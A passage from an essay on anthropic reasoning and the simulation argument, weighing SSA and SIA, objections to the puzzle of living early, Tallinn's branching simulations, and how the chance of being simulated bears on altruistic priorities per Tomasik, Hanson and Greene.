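If the reference class is all minds, SSA makes our early position strong evidence against a vast future with few simulations. But our early position mostly supports the theory that there is no vast future, which is the conclusion of the doomsday argument. Ngo's explanation would end up more probable than the theory that nobody comes after us only if its prior probability were more than twice as high.

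SIA also supports a future full of simulations, but for a different reason. The extra weight it gives to large populations exactly cancels the improbability of being early, so the result doesn't depend on F and our being early needs no explanation. The third theory comes out most probable only because it has the most people in our position. By the same reasoning, a theory on which someone fills the universe with simulations of you alone would be more probable still, unless you started out extremely confident that it was false. Critics of SIA consider this a serious fault because it lets people settle questions about the size of the universe without observing it.

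We may also be wrong to think that we live at a pivotal time. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill disputes the claim that we live at the most influential time, meaning the time when spending money directly can be expected to do the most good. He argues that very few of an astronomical number of people could live at such a time, so we would need extraordinary evidence to believe that we do. He also argues that people have become more influential over time, so later people will probably be more influential than we are. Even if he is right, we would still be surprisingly early.

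### Whether our position needs explaining

Some critics think there was never a puzzle. One of them points out that somebody has to live at the pivotal time, just as somebody has to be the world chess champion, and that the champion should not conclude she is dreaming only because so few people hold the title.

The comparison shows that a theory is not doubtful just because it puts someone in an unlikely position. But it does not answer Bostrom's argument, which depends on how many people have the same experience without being in that position. Suppose that on any given night one person in a million has a perfectly convincing dream of being the champion. That would be eight thousand of the world's eight billion people, compared with one real champion. Someone who knew only that she seemed to be the champion should conclude that she was probably dreaming.

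The same critic also imagines one person who lives every human life in turn, forgetting each one before the next begins. She spends ten thousand lives in the Stone Age and one at the pivotal time. The pivotal life is the only one in which she wonders why she lives at such an important moment, so she was bound to ask eventually and should not be surprised. This is a good reply to Ngo's puzzle. However, if she also lives through a million simulations of the pivotal period, she will ask the same question in each of them, so nearly every time she asks it, she will be in a simulation.

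Defenders of the puzzle can reply that unlikely events do matter when another theory would make them likely. Tallinn repeats a friend's advice that if you win a lottery at odds of one in ten, you should be glad, but if you win at odds of one in 10⁶⁰, you should assume you have misunderstood the rules. The advice makes sense because the chance that you misunderstood the rules is much higher than one in 10⁶⁰. Whether it applies to our place in time depends on which anthropic rule is right, since under SIA our place in time is not improbable.

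Another objection is that our evidence for a vast future comes from our own position. We learned about stars, computers and the possible size of civilisations by living in a technological society on Earth. According to this objection, we cannot use those observations to predict enormous numbers of later minds and then be surprised that we are not among them. A chance of 10⁻¹⁴ is like correctly guessing about 47 coin tosses in a row, which is little evidence compared with all the evidence behind the prediction.

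Nobody should count the same evidence twice, but a person who uses SSA with all minds as her reference class can avoid this by asking how probable all her observations are on each theory, including both what her telescopes show and how early she lives. The amount of evidence does not decide the question either, because most of it fits a short future as well as a long one. For example, telescopes would show the same galaxies whether or not anybody ever settles them. The objection is more convincing against someone who accepts a vast future on this evidence and only later treats her own early position as surprising.

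### Why we are not closer to the end

In Tallinn's branching scenario, simulated moments are concentrated near the end of each history. If the number of branches doubles every year, a random simulated moment has about a one in a thousand chance of being more than ten years from the end. A highly efficient search might double the branches far more often. We should then expect to be a fraction of a second from the end, but we seem to be at least months or years away.

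The objection is weaker if simulators branch rarely. A trader who wants to know how often different groups gain power might try new variations once every few years, and would learn more from running each branch longer than from restarting it every second. If all the branching happened at one point, every later year would contain the same number of simulated histories. But rarer branching weakens Tallinn's explanation, because fewer of the simulated moments would be concentrated in times like ours.

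How much the objection matters also depends on the anthropic rule. Suppose the number of histories at successive dates is 1, 2, 4 and 8, and we live at the date with eight. On one theory, the simulations end there, so 8 of the 15 simulated moments are at our date, or 53%. On another, the branches double twice more, to 16 and then 32, so only 8 of 63 moments are at our date, or 13%. If the reference class is all simulated moments, SSA favours the first theory by about four to one. Both theories put eight histories at our date, so SIA favours neither. Under SIA, then, our being some way from the end is not evidence against branching, but we also have no special reason to expect the end to be near.

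### How to act when one may be simulated

Most of our everyday reasons for acting would still hold if we discovered that we are simulated. Greene follows the philosopher David Chalmers in treating this as a discovery about what the world is made of. Our hands and neighbours would still exist, and we would still feel pain.

Tallinn gives two further reasons to act as if our world were original. Simulators presumably care about the results, so what people do in a simulation still affects the world outside. And some of our copies probably are in an original world, where their actions have much larger consequences. He quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should behave like Napoleon, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right.

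This remark leaves out the patients. If a million of them reason exactly as Napoleon does, his decision also settles how they treat their nurses. Brian Tomasik applies this idea to altruism in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). He suggests that you think of yourself as deciding for all your copies at once, instead of asking whether you are simulated.

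Most simulations probably end early, because simulating a long future takes an enormous amount of computing. Suppose there are a million short simulations for each original world. Helping people alive today does good in all 1,000,001 worlds, while improving the distant future does good only in the original. Work on the distant future is therefore better only if it does more than 1,000,001 times as much good in that world. Someone who counts only the good she does in her own world, and gives herself a one in 1,000,001 chance of being in the original, gets the same answer. Tomasik shows that the two methods agree more generally.

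He also makes a rough estimate. He supposes that a given amount of future experience is 10,000 times as important to influence as the same amount today, mainly because some of it may be very intense, but that it is 1,000 times harder to influence. Write e for the amount of experience on Earth in the near term divided by the amount in an average civilisation's future, and p for the share of all future experience that belongs to simulated planets at a stage like ours. Then work on the distant future is better than short-term help by a factor of:

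10 ÷ (e + p)

Tomasik thinks e may be below 10⁻³⁰. If there were no simulations, the factor would then be at least 10³¹. With his guess of one in a million for p, the factor falls to about ten million. If Ngo's explanation were right and simulations made up half of all experience, it would be only 20. Short-term help would then be as good as influencing the distant future if the latter were 20 times harder than Tomasik assumes. These inputs are all guesses, and Tomasik does not think they settle which kind of work is better.

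The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people in short simulations should live more for today and worry less about strangers, since a simulation of a party might contain only the guests. Tomasik replies that simulations of one particular person are probably rare compared with simulations of many people. Hanson's suggestion is also less relevant to simulations run for trade, because a trader who wants to know which values win would need to model much of society. She might still leave out the inner lives of people with little influence on the outcome.

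People in a trader's simulation might hope to influence how the trader treats civilisations like theirs. Tomasik compares the effect of one simulation among many to that of a single reply in a survey of 5,000 people. But if similar people in many simulations choose alike, their choices count together. If they appear in 1% of 10,000 simulated histories, changing their decision changes 100 results. The results would remain accurate even if everyone in the simulations suspected they were simulated and acted on it, because people in the original worlds would do the same.

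The makers of a simulated civilisation might shut it down if it started running its own simulations. Greene points out that all the computing would ultimately take place on the makers' machines, and that the simplest way to stop a program from using too much computing power is to end it. The makers could instead alter the simulated people so that they no longer wanted to run simulations, but this would spoil any research into how such people behave. Greene therefore doubts that creating simulation technology would do more good than harm. In a trader's simulation, however, choosing not to run simulations might not help for long, since the trader has little reason to keep the simulation going once the civilisation's values have settled.

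The possibility of being simulated makes almost no difference to whether someone should take part in ECL. Suppose we add a trillion simulated agents to the earlier example of two groups of a billion agents, and that they reason the same way but control no resources outside their simulations. An agent's decision to help is still evidence about the billion original agents in each group, so the condition for helping stays the same if her correlations with them do. The only difference is that her personal sacrifice, already negligible, matters even less because she probably has nothing real to give up.
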